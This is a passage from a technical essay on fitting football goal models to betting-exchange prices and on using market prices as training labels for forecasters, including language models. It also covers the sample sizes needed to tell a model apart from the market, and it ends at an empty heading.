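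A steady rise has several possible causes. One is that teams may really score more often as a match goes on. Divos and colleagues cite a study of 4,012 English matches in the 1990s that found a gradual increase. A modeller can allow for this by replacing the fraction of time left with the share of goals in past matches that came after that minute.

The rise can also come from misjudging the time remaining. In the Everton match, the fitted total reached 10.5 goals per 90 minutes by the 85th minute. Feng and colleagues ignored stoppage time, so they spread the market's expectation of about 0.58 further goals over only five minutes. If traders expected five minutes of stoppage time, the correct figure would be 5.3, still well above the 3.8 at kick-off. Small errors in the expected finishing time matter more as the end approaches. In the Premier League, Clegg and colleagues found that second-half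 stoppage time rose from an average of 5.2 minutes in 2022/23 to 7.1 the following season, when referees received new guidance, so an estimate based on past matches can soon be out of date.

Stoppage time is a less likely explanation for the Euro 2012 results, because Divos seems to have allowed for it. His later thesis, *Modelling of the In-Play Football Betting Market* (2020), reports fitted rates for Spain against Italy that correspond to a match of about 94 minutes.

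A third possibility is that the prices are biased. Late in matches, Betfair customers lose heavily on unlikely outcomes, which is consistent with prices that overstate the chance of another goal. If the market gave a late goal a 5% chance when the real chance was 1.5%, the fitted rate would be 3.4 times the true rate.

A modeller can separate these causes by comparing the further goals expected from the fitted rates at, for example, the 80th minute with the goals scored after it, across many matches. If the two agree on average, the rise reflects real scoring patterns. If the teams score fewer goals than expected, the clock or the prices are wrong.

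The fitted rates also fluctuated a great deal as they rose. Divos and colleagues estimated a volatility of 0.51. If the movements were permanent, the change in the log rate over a whole match would have a standard deviation of about that size, but the estimated increases had a standard deviation of only 0.16 across matches. Much of the minute-to-minute movement must therefore have reversed itself, as noise from thin quotes would. Averaging the fitted rates over several minutes, or penalising large changes from one minute to the next, should reduce such noise when there has been no goal or red card.

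#### Patterns in the leftover errors

If the model were correct, every goal line would imply the same expected total. Divos checked this by converting each line separately, using the results of 25,464 past matches and the quotes less than a minute into Spain against Italy. Stated as expected goals, his figures are:

| Goal line | Share of past matches below the line | Expected goals, past matches | Expected goals, Spain–Italy quotes |
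|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 2.56 | 1.89–2.05 |
| 2.5 | 49.5% | 2.70 | 2.16–2.17 |
| 4.5 | 86.0% | 2.72 | 2.19–2.24 |
| 6.5 | 97.7% | 2.78 | 2.29–2.33 |

The implied total rises with the line in both cases. Low-scoring and very high-scoring matches are more common than a single Poisson distribution predicts, and Divos concludes that market prices reflect this.

The historical figures are weak evidence about any one match, because pooling fixtures with different expected scores produces more goalless draws and more high-scoring games than a single Poisson distribution predicts, even if each match follows its own Poisson distribution exactly. The Spain–Italy quotes avoid that problem because they cover a single match. The ranges at 2.5 and 6.5 don't overlap, so the gap between buying and selling prices can't explain the difference. But bettors who overpay for longshots would create the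 same pattern. The total implied by the 2.5 line gives a 0.7% probability of seven or more goals, while the quotes imply between 0.9% and 1.0%. Longshot bias could easily account for a difference that small, and one match isn't enough to tell whether it does.

Divos removes the errors by letting the scoring rate depend on both the time and the number of goals already scored. Let F(K, t) be the probability that the match has had at most K goals by time t. This can fall only when a match with exactly K goals gets another one, so the rate in that situation must be

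rate(K, t) = − [rate of change of F(K, t) over time] / [F(K, t) − F(K − 1, t)]

When he simulated 10,000 matches with these rates, he recovered the market's price at every goal line. This perfect fit doesn't test whether the model is right, because the model has a free parameter for every price. The quotes also covered only the full-time total, so he had to assume how the probabilities developed before full time.

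The simpler model's errors may be more useful to a forecaster than a perfect fit. An isolated error suggests a stale or mistyped price. An error in the same direction in every match, such as too few draws, suggests that the model is missing a feature. An error that grows steadily towards the longest odds may come from a bias in the prices, which a more flexible model would copy.

### Price-implied rates and true rates

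Even if the model fitted every quote exactly, it would give the scoring rates implied by the prices, which may differ from the rates at which the teams actually score. Divos and colleagues' model has one pair of rates for real scoring and another for prices, and they prove that the two pairs can differ without creating an arbitrage, a way to profit with no risk of loss.

Suppose a match has a true expected total of 2.6 goals, but every price is consistent with 2.8. The market then gives over 2.5 goals a 53.1% chance, although the true chance is 48.2%. Anyone who lays that bet will make money on average, but will still lose on nearly half of such matches. Arbitrage keeps prices consistent with one another, but it doesn't correct this error, because no combination of bets at consistent prices guarantees a profit.

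The two sets of rates could differ because traders share a mistaken belief, or because they want extra compensation for a particular risk. *Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets* (Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton, 2021) found mispricing on a betting exchange both before and during matches. Whelan's much larger sample suggests that Betfair's match odds before kick-off are nearly unbiased on average, which supports using them to fit the difference between two teams. It provides less evidence about total goals, since he tested only home wins, draws and away wins.

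The theory is also useful when prices are wrong, because valuing an unquoted bet consistently with the rest of the market, or hedging one bet with another, requires the rates implied by prices. A forecaster needs the true rates, so before using fitted rates as forecasts, a modeller should group past matches by fitted total and check, for example, that those with a fitted total near 2.8 averaged about 2.8 goals.

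### Ratings and blends

Fitting one match at a time gives a scoring rate for each team, but it cannot separate the effects of attack and defence. A high rate for the home team could mean that its attack is strong or that its opponent's defence is weak. Clegg and colleagues therefore adjust each side's combined scoring parameter, not the separate attack and defence strengths behind it.

The adjustments can be large. In the first round of matches evaluated, the biggest one added 26 minutes to Leicester's expected time to score against Manchester United. Of the 20 adjustments, nine lengthened the expected time and eleven shortened it. Market prices differed from the model based on past goals in their estimates for individual teams, but not for scoring in general.

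Estimating each team's strength separately requires prices from more than one match. One method is to give each team an Elo rating, which rises when the team does better than expected and falls when it does worse. Goto and colleagues describe work by Wunderlich and Memmert that calculates these ratings from betting odds instead of match results. If a team's rating implies an expected score of 0.60, counting a draw as half a win, and the odds imply 0.70, its rating rises even if it goes on to lose. Using odds removes much of the luck in individual results, but any persistent bias in the odds towards a popular club also enters its rating.

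A modeller can also fit team strengths to the odds on the winner of a tournament. A team's chance of winning depends on its opponents as well as its own strength, so the modeller has to simulate the whole tournament and adjust the strengths until the simulated chances match the odds. Goto and colleagues cite a study by Leitner and others in which odds-based forecasts predicted Euro 2008 better than FIFA's rankings did. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one tournament and official rankings are an easy standard to beat.

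Some models use odds as inputs without being forced to reproduce them. Clegg and colleagues describe a model by Titman and others in which pre-match odds are explanatory variables for the scoring rates. The model is fitted to past matches to estimate how strongly goals depend on the odds, so it can correct a consistent bias in them. However, it has no separate strength for each team.

Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2018), in *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores*, blend the two sources directly. For each team in each match, they set

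scoring rate = w × (rate from past results) + (1 − w) × (rate from odds)

The first scoring rate comes from attack and defence strengths that change from season to season. The second comes from the match odds of seven bookmakers. The method finds the pair of Poisson rates implied by each bookmaker's odds, then treats the seven values for each team as noisy measurements of one underlying rate. As printed, the two equations for these rates use the probabilities of "home win or draw" and "away win". These always sum to one, so the equations give only one condition, and a replication should match the home win and away win probabilities instead. The method also uses no over/under prices, so any error in the draw probability can affect the estimate of total goals.

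The blend did not clearly improve on the odds. When Egidi and colleagues removed the margin with Shin's method, the odds alone gave the actual results slightly more probability on average in all four leagues tested. With plain normalisation, the odds alone did better in three leagues, and the blend did better in La Liga by only 0.4553 to 0.4549.

They estimated a separate weight w for each team in each match, and took the estimates for 2,754 German matches as evidence that past results and odds contain comparable amounts of information. That conclusion is doubtful because each w is estimated from only one team's goals in one match, so it will stay close to the starting assumption. If that assumption treats both sources equally, as a neutral one normally would, the weights will cluster around one half even when one source adds nothing. A single w for the whole league would be a better test,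 because it would be estimated from all 2,754 matches.

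## Training a forecaster on prices as well as outcomes

Goal rates fitted to one match's prices describe only that match. A modeller who trains a forecaster on many events wants a general rule for turning information, such as past results or news, into a probability. Each training event needs a label, the value the forecast should come close to. The label is usually the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, but the modeller can instead use a market price or a combination of the two.

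### Noise against bias

Suppose an event's true probability is 0.5 and its price is 0.53. The outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, is 0.5 away from the true probability either way, so its squared error as a label is 0.25. The price's squared error is 0.0009, which makes it a far better label for a single event.

More events change the comparison. The average of N independent outcomes with the same probability p has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, which shrinks as N grows. If every price is too high by b, the average price is still too high by b. The outcomes become the better guide when

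N > p(1 − p) / b²

Here that is 0.25/0.0009, so one such price is worth about 280 comparable outcomes.

A blend does better than either. If v is the variance of the average outcome, the expected squared error is lowest when the price has a weight of v/(v + b²). For a true probability of 0.5 and a price error of three percentage points, this gives:

| Comparable outcomes | Typical error of their average (points) | Best weight on the price | Typical error of the blend (points) |
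|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.996 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.74 | 2.6 |
| 280 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

Only the error that prices share counts towards b, because random errors in individual prices also average out. The break-even point therefore varies widely between markets. In Whelan's data on Betfair's pre-match odds, outcomes priced at 10% happened about 10.16% of the time. If this estimate is right, a forecaster would need more than 30,000 comparable outcomes to improve on the price. Near the end of a match, when a 5% price can mean a true chance of 1.5%, about twelve would be enough.

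*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends prices as labels for events with few close parallels and outcomes for events with many. Its example of an event with few parallels is the US presidential election, which happens every four years and differs each time. The difficulty is deciding which events are comparable. Football has thousands of similar matches, but a newly promoted team may have played only a handful of them.

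#### Later prices as labels

A price from after the forecast can also serve as a label. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of passing a rocket test in February, and its chance of a successful launch by June is 80% if it passes and 20% if it fails. In December, the probability of a successful launch is therefore 50%. The February price after the test will be 0.8 or 0.2, so its variance as a label is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the outcome.

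If traders in December put the chance of passing the test at 60%, the December price would be 0.56. The February price would be free of this error because everyone would know the test result by then. With these numbers, February prices become the better label after 25 comparable events. In simulations of this kind, Lee and colleagues found that later prices fell between early prices and outcomes in both noise and bias, and were sometimes the best label when the number of events was moderate. Later prices are also available for events that have not yet ended.

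### A test with football ratings

The odds-based Elo ratings mentioned earlier provide a direct comparison of the two labels. Wunderlich and Memmert (2018), in *The Betting Odds Rating System*, calculated Elo ratings from nearly 15,000 matches in four leagues and two European competitions. After each match, a team's rating changes by

k × (score − expected score)

The standard version uses the actual result as the score, counting a draw as half a win, while the modified version uses the score implied by bookmakers' average odds before the match.

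They tested the forecasts on the last five seasons. These are the average log losses, converted from base 2:

| Forecast | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Bookmakers' odds | 0.956 |
| Elo from odds | 0.964 |
| Elo from goal differences | 0.971 |
| Elo from results | 0.973 |

Replacing results with odds closed half the gap between the ordinary Elo forecast and the market. Much of any single result is luck, so ratings can respond more strongly to odds than to results. The best value of k, the multiplier that sets the size of each rating update, was 14 for results and 175 for odds. If a team with an expected score of 0.60 wins, the results-based system adds only 5.6 points to its rating. If the odds put that team's expected score at 0.65, the odds-based system adds 8.8 points.

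Wunderlich and Memmert chose k by its performance on the test, which makes all three ratings look slightly better than they are. The conclusion hardly depends on this choice, since the odds-based ratings still beat the goal-based ones significantly with k as low as 30 or as high as 400.

The odds-based forecast also used outcomes. The researchers fitted a regression to the results of about 4,500 matches to convert differences in ratings into probabilities. The forecast therefore used prices to estimate each team's current strength, for which there are few relevant results, and outcomes to estimate the relationship between strength and winning, which all the matches share.

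### Three designs for language models

#### A band beside the price

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used crowd forecasts to select training examples. Some of the crowd forecasts came from prediction markets such as Polymarket, and others from forecasting sites without prices. For each question and date, the researchers generated 16 forecasts with written reasoning and kept those that were closer to the outcome than the crowd was, but by no more than 15 percentage points. If the crowd said 60% and the event happened, they kept forecasts between 60% and 75%.

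They then averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's, so in this example the model's target was at most 67.5%. Of 73,632 forecasts, they kept 13,253 and fine-tuned GPT-4 on the latest 6,000. The limit was meant to prevent overconfidence, because without it the selection would favour forecasts that happened to be extreme in the right direction.

Their full system averaged forecasts from the fine-tuned model and an ordinary GPT-4. It had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.186 without the fine-tuned model and 0.149 for the crowd, so fine-tuning closed about a fifth of the gap to the crowd. On Polymarket questions, the system scored 0.172 and the market 0.127. These results come from 2023 models, which are now far out of date. The researchers did not test fine-tuning without the 15-point limit, so the contribution of the crowd forecasts is unknown.

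Lee and colleagues describe the same band as a definition of a correct answer, which would make it a reward for reinforcement learning. If the band includes its endpoints, this all-or-nothing reward encourages a forecaster to copy the market price. Repeating the price counts as correct whatever the outcome, while moving away from it risks landing on the wrong side.

#### A blended label for mergers

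Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, trained GPT-4o to forecast whether announced company takeovers would go through. There is no betting exchange here, so they inferred probabilities from share prices. Suppose a buyer offers $50 a share, and the shares trade at $46 but would fall to $30 if the deal collapsed. Ignoring interest, the implied probability of a good outcome for shareholders is

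(46 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 80%

The $30 is estimated from the share price before the announcement and later stock market movements. If the true figure were $35, the same share price would imply 73%. These labels can therefore be wrong even when the shares are priced correctly.

For the probability of a bad outcome, the training label was

α × (1 − market probability a week later) + (1 − α) × outcome

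where the outcome is 1 if the deal collapsed without a better offer. The weight α starts at 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls smoothly to zero as it nears its resolution. With the market at 80%, the first label would be 0.76 for a deal that later collapsed and 0.06 for one that succeeded. The week's delay gives the market time to digest the news. At a weight of 0.3, the blend cuts the variance from the outcome by about half and keeps 30% of any bias in the price.

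On 404 later deals, the model had a Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.181 when trained without the market blend. The improvement came entirely from calibration, where the error fell from 0.081 to 0.039. The blend made the model slightly worse at separating good deals from bad ones, which raised the Brier score by about 0.012.

The market's probabilities scored 0.229, or 0.199 after a correction fitted to past deals. That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the score gives failed and successful deals equal total weight, although only about 14% of deals failed. Someone who knew only that frequency would get the best score by forecasting 50% every time, so the score does not reward true probabilities. The training data also contained repeated copies of failed deals, which pushes forecasts in the direction the score favours.

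The test of the blend is fairer because both versions of the model had those repeated deals. But blending in any moderate probability would make the labels less extreme, so pulling every label towards the base rate by the same amount might have helped almost as much. Training a third version that way would show how much the information in the prices contributed.

#### Prices as true probabilities

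Levy went furthest, treating Polymarket prices as if they were the true probabilities. He used the 512 most heavily traded markets and gave small Qwen models a news summary for each. He trained the models with GRPO, in which a model answers the same question many times and answers that score above the group's average become more likely. Each answer was scored by its expected log loss, calculated as if the market price were correct.

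By this measure, the loss fell from 1.66 to 0.42 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 0.98 to 0.31 for one with 3 billion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.62. Larger Qwen models did no better after training, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries.

These figures measure agreement with the market, not accuracy. A model that copied every price would get the best possible score, and one that knew the true probabilities would score worse wherever the market was wrong. The results show that small models can learn to reproduce prices from news summaries better than Claude did without training, but not which model would forecast the events better.

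Levy also compared the two kinds of label in a simulation. He took school maths problems with answers from 25 to 75 and treated each answer as a probability. He trained one model on the answers and others on random outcomes, so that an answer of 60 became 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. After 512 problems, the model trained on answers gave the original answer 75% of the time. The models trained on random outcomes did so 65% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. A model rewarded only for using the right format scored about 67.5%, so training on random outcomes didn't help.

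The simulation overstates the case for prices because its labels were exactly right, unlike market prices. Its training method was also unusually bad for training on outcomes. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that standard GRPO makes models overconfident when they train on random outcomes, while two other methods left them well calibrated.

This happens because GRPO divides the differences in reward within each group by their standard deviation. Suppose the true probability is 80% and a model's answers are split between 70% and 90%. Under squared error, 90% is better by 0.08 if the event happens, and 70% is better by 0.32 if it does not. Since the event happens four times as often as not, the two answers are equally good on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The 90% answer then scores higher four times out of five,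 and its loss the fifth time is no longer large enough to offset those gains, so training pushes the model towards extreme forecasts.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy accepts that this weakens his results for outcomes. The simple remedy is to subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, as *Future-as-Label* (2026) does when training a larger Qwen model on outcomes alone.

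In another of Levy's experiments, models trained on the outcomes of Manifold and Metaculus questions ended up answering 50% every time, which he attributes to noise in the outcomes. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, likewise warn that rewards based only on outcomes may lead a model to predict only base rates. But Levy's experiment also used different questions from the Polymarket one and replaced the news summaries with old versions of Wikipedia articles, so it cannot isolate the effect of the label. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Turtel and others in which training on outcomes did work, improving a 14-billion-parameter model's Brier score on Polymarket questions from 0.214 to about 0.197.

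### Can a forecaster trained on prices beat them?

Lee and colleagues warn that a forecaster trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market. Under squared error or log loss, the forecast with the lowest training loss is the average price of events with the same inputs, so it retains any error those prices share, such as favourite-longshot bias.

A forecaster with the same information as the traders is a narrow exception, because it could average away random errors in individual prices. If these errors are typically three percentage points, removing them would improve the Brier score by only 0.0009, though the gain could be larger in a thin market. Few forecasters have all of the traders' information. Wunderlich and Memmert, for example, used ratings that contain nothing about injuries or line-ups, and expected from the start that the ratings would not beat the odds.

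The objection is much weaker when training also uses outcomes. The forecasts of Jajal and colleagues had a correlation of only 0.36 with the market's probabilities, little more than the 0.30 for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. A conventional machine-learning model that received the market probability as an input had a correlation of 0.75. Giving prices a modest weight in the labels therefore need not produce a copy of the market, although a low correlation alone does not show that the forecasts contain information that the prices lack.

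Lee and colleagues suggest training on outcomes with a penalty for moving away from the price, and using a smaller penalty for markets with few participants. With log loss, this can be equivalent to blending the labels. If the penalty is λ times the expected log loss under the market price, the price has a weight of λ/(1 + λ) in the blended label. A λ of 0.43 therefore gives a weight of 0.3, the starting weight for the merger forecasts. A fixed weight leaves some of the market's bias in the forecasts however many events there are, so the weight should fall as comparable outcomes accumulate.

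Alternatively, the modeller can use prices only for the parts of the problem where outcomes are scarce. In football, the modeller would estimate home advantage and the frequency of draws from results, and use odds to estimate the strength of a team that has just changed its manager. Correcting the prices for any known bias before using them as labels also helps.

Whichever design the modeller uses, they should choose the weight on prices that gives the best score on later outcomes. Choosing the weight by agreement with market prices, which Levy's score measures, would favour the forecaster that copies the market most closely. Combining the finished forecast with the market's is a separate step that can help even a forecaster trained only on outcomes.

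## Why a level score in a small test does not show equality with the market

A model fitted to market prices starts out close to the market, and a few hundred matches will rarely show which is better. The Premier League study by Clegg and colleagues produced both a near-tie with Betfair and a clear loss to it on the same 280 matches.

### Level at kick-off, behind during play

Their main model forecasts how long each team will take to score. Instead of the Poisson model's constant scoring rate, it uses a Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, the shape γ. The chance of a goal t minutes after the last one is proportional to t^(γ − 1), so the model reduces to the Poisson when γ is 1. The researchers estimated γ at 1.17 from 1,236 earlier matches, which means the chance of a goal rises slowly while nobody scores. In the ten minutes after a goal, it averages 29% below its level thirty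 minutes after the goal.

The model also accounts for red cards and shots. One extra player shortens a team's expected time to its next goal by about a third, and each shot beyond the usual number for that stage of the match shortens it by about 1.6%. Every minute, the model simulates the rest of the match 10,000 times from the current score and counts the home wins, draws and away wins.

Every forecast below except the last starts from Betfair's kick-off prices:

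| Forecast | RPS at kick-off | Log loss at kick-off | RPS, all minutes | Log loss, all minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betfair | 0.2012 | 0.9755 | 0.1281 | 0.6831 |
| Weibull model | 0.2008 | 0.9747 | 0.1325 | 0.7063 |
| Cox process | 0.2017 | 0.9753 | 0.1329 | 0.7068 |
| Poisson model | 0.2011 | 0.9744 | 0.1332 | 0.7084 |
| Regression on odds, score and time | 0.2044 | 0.9901 | 0.1381 | 0.7401 |
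| Birth process | 0.2011 | 0.9740 | 0.1395 | 0.7492 |
| Weibull model, past results only | 0.2102 | 0.9987 | 0.1358 | 0.7184 |

At kick-off, the fitted Weibull model scored 0.0004 better than Betfair in RPS and 0.0008 better in log loss. Betfair was more accurate, with its most likely result occurring in 56.8% of matches and the model's in 55.4%, a difference of four matches.

Over all 27,710 minutes, Betfair scored better than the model on every measure. The gap was 0.0044 in RPS (95% interval 0.0026 to 0.0062), 0.023 in log loss (0.013 to 0.034) and 1.0 percentage point in accuracy (0.3 to 1.8). Wheatcroft points out that a difference in log loss can be read directly as a ratio of probabilities, so a gap of 0.023 means that Betfair gave the actual result about 2.3% more probability than the model did, on a geometric average.

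This lead includes the benefit of the two-minute shift in Betfair's prices. Without the shift, the gap was 0.0005. If that gap varied between matches as much as the larger gap did, detecting it reliably would take about 7,400 matches.

#### How much of the accuracy comes from the prices

Fitting the Weibull model to kick-off prices improved its RPS over all minutes from 0.1358 to 0.1325. The plain Poisson model, fitted to the same prices, scored 0.1332 without using shots, red cards or the time since the last goal. All the differences between the two models therefore improved RPS by only 0.0007. Clegg and colleagues conclude that most of their model's accuracy comes from the information taken from the market.

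Good prices were not enough on their own, however. The regression in the table used the kick-off odds, the goal difference and the minutes remaining, but had no model of how goals arrive. It scored 0.1381, worse than the Weibull model, which used no prices. A simple goal model seems necessary, while the refinements beyond it add little.

The birth process had the best log loss in the table at kick-off but the worst over all minutes. It revises each team's scoring rate too strongly in response to the goals seen so far. In a goalless match, it cuts the rates by 30% after 20 minutes and by 50% at half-time, which makes draws look too likely.

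### Where the model falls behind

Splitting the Brier score into reliability and resolution shows how the model's errors differ in kind from Betfair's. The scores here average the squared error over the three results rather than summing it, so they are a third of the summed three-outcome Brier score.

| Forecast | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betfair | 0.1330 | 0.00047 | 0.0886 | 1.01 |
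| Weibull model | 0.1374 | 0.00095 | 0.0848 | 0.90 |
| Poisson model | 0.1375 | 0.00092 | 0.0847 | 0.89 |
| Weibull model, past results and shots | 0.1397 | 0.00062 | 0.0826 | 0.89 |

The fitted Weibull model trails Betfair by 0.0044. Most of that gap, 0.0038, is in resolution, meaning that the model fails to separate situations that Betfair's traders distinguish. Only about 0.0005 is in reliability. Perfectly correcting the model's probabilities would remove its whole reliability penalty of 0.00095 but still leave about four fifths of the gap.

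Part of the shortfall in resolution must come from the two-minute shift, but the study gives no decomposition for unshifted prices, so the size of that part is unknown.

The model is also somewhat overconfident. Outcomes it gave a 40% to 60% or 80% to 90% chance happened less often than it predicted. The unusual 2024/25 season can't fully explain this. It had the second-highest number of away wins in Premier League history, which might have hurt any forecaster that relied on home favourites, but Betfair's calibration slope was 1.01 on the same matches.

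### How many matches a near-tie needs

Suppose the market's probability p for a yes-or-no event is correct and the model says p + e. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The difference between their squared errors is

(p + e − y)² − (p − y)² = e² + 2e(p − y)

On average y equals p, so the second term averages zero and the expected gap is e². The standard deviation of the gap is

2e √(p(1 − p))

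For a 50% event and an error of two percentage points, the expected gap is 0.0004 and its standard deviation is 0.02, fifty times as large. A single result is therefore almost no evidence of which forecast was better.

The standard error of an average over n independent events is the standard deviation divided by √n. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the gap if the expected gap is 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power. Solving for n gives

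n = 2.8² × 4p(1 − p) / e²

With p = 0.5 and e = 0.02, this is about 19,600 events. At one event per match, that would take more than 50 Premier League seasons.

| Model's typical error (points) | Events needed at p = 50% | Seasons of 380 matches | Events needed at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,400 | 206 | 50,200 |
| 2 | 19,600 | 52 | 12,500 |
| 5 | 3,100 | 8 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 780 | 2 | 500 |

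Halving the error quadruples the number of events. The errors need not all be in the same direction, because squaring removes the sign.

The 27,710 minutes in the Premier League study do not get round this problem, because they come from only 280 matches.

#### Three outcomes instead of one

Forecasting three results does not triple the evidence from a match either. Suppose the true chances of a home win, a draw and an away win are 44%, 26% and 30%, and the model gives the home side two percentage points too much and the away side two too little. The expected RPS gap is again 0.0004, with a standard deviation of 0.017. Detecting the gap would take about 14,100 such matches, or 37 seasons.

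With 280 matches, the standard error of the score difference would be 0.0010, two and a half times the expected gap. The worse forecaster would score better than the market 35% of the time, and about 20% of the time it would lead by at least 0.0004, the margin seen at kick-off. The near-tie is therefore unsurprising even if the fitted model is typically wrong by two percentage points.

Log loss can need fewer matches than the RPS, although 280 are too few with any score. If the model's error instead moved two points between the draw and the away win, log loss would need about 10,900 matches and the RPS about 16,500. Wheatcroft's simulations also favoured log loss overall, and when the two forecasts were very close, the RPS identified the true forecaster least often.

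Under log loss, when the error is small, the standard deviation of the gap is roughly the square root of twice the expected gap, so the number of independent events needed to detect the gap is about 16 divided by its expected size. A true difference of 0.0008, the size of the model's lead at kick-off, would take about 20,000 matches to detect.

#### Checks against simulations

*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, an article from the forecasting site Metaculus, tests the same problem by simulating a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, and forecasters whose log-odds contain random noise. Over 50 independent questions, the noisiest forecaster still beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, even though its expected log loss was worse by 0.08. A forecaster with half as much noise won about 24% of the time. The rule for log loss gives the same two percentages,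 which suggests the approximation works even for fairly large errors.

According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to distinguish a good forecaster from a great one. For events near 50%, a test with 1,000 independent questions would reliably detect a typical error of about nine percentage points. That may be enough to separate two language models, but a model fitted to exchange prices should be much closer to the market than nine points.

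Larger gaps take fewer matches to establish. Pitcan's 2,660 matches were enough to show that the market beat his Dixon–Coles model, because the market's lead was about seventeen times the gap expected from a two-point error.

Small samples can also make the market look beatable when it is not. In *Are Betting Markets Inefficient?*, Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues (2024) simulated fully efficient betting markets and found that statistically significant biases were still likely in single seasons. In 14 seasons of real football odds, they found biases in some seasons, but these did not persist or spread systematically across leagues. A researcher who studied only one of those seasons could have reported a flaw that had disappeared by the next.

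### Reasons to expect a shortfall

Clegg and colleagues do not treat their model's lead over Betfair at kick-off as real. They write that Betfair would probably outperform the price-fitted models "at scale". They did not test this on a larger sample, but there are good reasons to expect it.

The kick-off forecast uses no information about the match beyond Betfair's prices. The model adds only general patterns from past matches, such as how the chance of a goal changes over time. If Betfair's result prices already give the best probabilities derivable from this information, the model cannot beat their expected score and can equal it only by reproducing those probabilities exactly.

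The fit generally cannot reproduce the prices exactly, because it reduces eight prices to two parameters, and those prices contain seven separate values (the three result probabilities sum to one). For example, if traders know that a draw would suit both teams in the last match of a group, they may raise the probability of a draw by more than the expected number of goals would justify. Two scoring parameters cannot represent that belief, so the fit spreads the error over the other outcomes.

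The model may also have a structural error that affects every match. Clegg and colleagues cite a study of more than four decades of German league football in which the conceding team's scoring rate fell by about 10% after a goal and recovered within roughly ten minutes. Their Weibull model implies that both teams' scoring rates fall, and by more than the study found. Fitting the model to kick-off prices can offset part of this error before the match, but the error can return once play begins and the model has to update.

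A poor estimate of stoppage time seems to matter less. Giving the basic Weibull model the exact length of each match improved its log loss only from 0.749 to 0.747.

The model includes goals, red cards and the number of shots, but it omits injuries, substitutions and changes of formation, which traders can see during play. Betfair's advantage was consistent from the 30th minute onwards and grew at the start of the second half, after traders had the whole interval to think about the first half. This timing suggests that real information contributes to the advantage, although the two-minute shift makes it look larger than it is.

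At kick-off, the shortfall may be very small. The fits by Divos and colleagues had a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points at tightly quoted prices. If the Premier League fits are equally close and the market is right, the expected RPS gap is about 0.000016, and detecting it would take about 350,000 matches. A modeller who only wants a sensible starting point for in-play forecasts could ignore this gap.

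### Could a fit improve on the prices?

The argument for a shortfall assumes that the result prices are correct. Real prices contain some noise, and fitting a model to several of them together might remove part of it. In an ordinary least-squares fit of two parameters to seven equally noisy and independent values, the fitted values keep on average only two sevenths of the noise variance. If this reduction in noise were larger than the error from the model's structure, the fitted probabilities would be more accurate than the prices they came from.

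The kick-off scores are consistent with this possibility. All four goal models fitted to Betfair's prices had a slightly better log loss than Betfair. These four scores are not independent, because the models were fitted to the same prices and scored on the same 280 results. A run of matches that happened to suit one model would have suited them all.

The possible gain from smoothing is also limited in a busy market. The over/under prices mainly fix the total number of goals, so the fit copies most of the noise in the balance between the two teams and can smooth mainly the draw. If the last trade on the draw is at either 3.9 or 3.95, the implied probability is about 0.16 percentage points from the midpoint of the two. A model that underestimated every draw probability by one percentage point would add almost forty times as much expected squared error as smoothing this noise could remove.

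Simulation error may also cancel the gain. The standard error of 0.44 points in a simulated draw probability worsens the score seven times as much as the noise in the last trade does. Reusing the random numbers from the fit would avoid some of this error, and a Poisson model avoids all of it.

Smoothing can help more in thin markets. If the back and lay prices imply probabilities five points apart, a last trade at either price is 2.5 points from the midpoint. Removing most of that noise would justify a structural error of one point. But the midpoint of the current offers would remove the same noise without any model, so a fair test should include it.

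Whelan found late overpricing of longshots, which could also help a model that starts from kick-off prices. In the Premier League study, any such help was too small to offset Betfair's advantage over the whole match.

### Data that would test the expectation

Whelan's Betfair files contain most of the data needed for a kick-off test. They include the last traded prices before kick-off for the results of 214,992 matches, and for a similar number of matches in each of six total-goals markets, from 0.5 to 5.5 goals. They also include the best offers on each side at one-second intervals, so a researcher can calculate midpoints.

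A direct test would fit the Poisson model to each match's prices, then compare the scores of the fitted result probabilities with those of Betfair's, match by match. With the 200,622 matches that Whelan used to test for bias, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a typical error of about half a percentage point. If the fit were as close as Divos and colleagues' results suggest, even this test could find no clear difference. But that result would show that any difference is too small to matter for most purposes, which a test on 280 matches cannot show.

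Dividing the matches by trading volume would help explain the result. Noise should be greatest in the thinnest markets, so if the fitted model helps by smoothing out noise, it should do best there. Structural errors should remain in busy markets, where there is little noise to remove. Comparing a model fitted only to the result prices with one fitted to all the prices would show whether the total-goals markets add anything useful.

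An in-play test is harder to build. Whelan's files do not record when the first half ended or the second began, so a researcher would need to match them with a separate record of events. FBref, the website that supplied the Premier League study's shot data, has since lost access to those statistics. The Poisson model would be the practical choice because it uses only the goals and the clock, and it scored just 0.0007 worse than the full model. Betfair's most detailed files record the offers every 50 milliseconds, so a researcher could compare a forecast with the price at the same moment instead of two minutes later.

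### A second near-tie, on 54 questions

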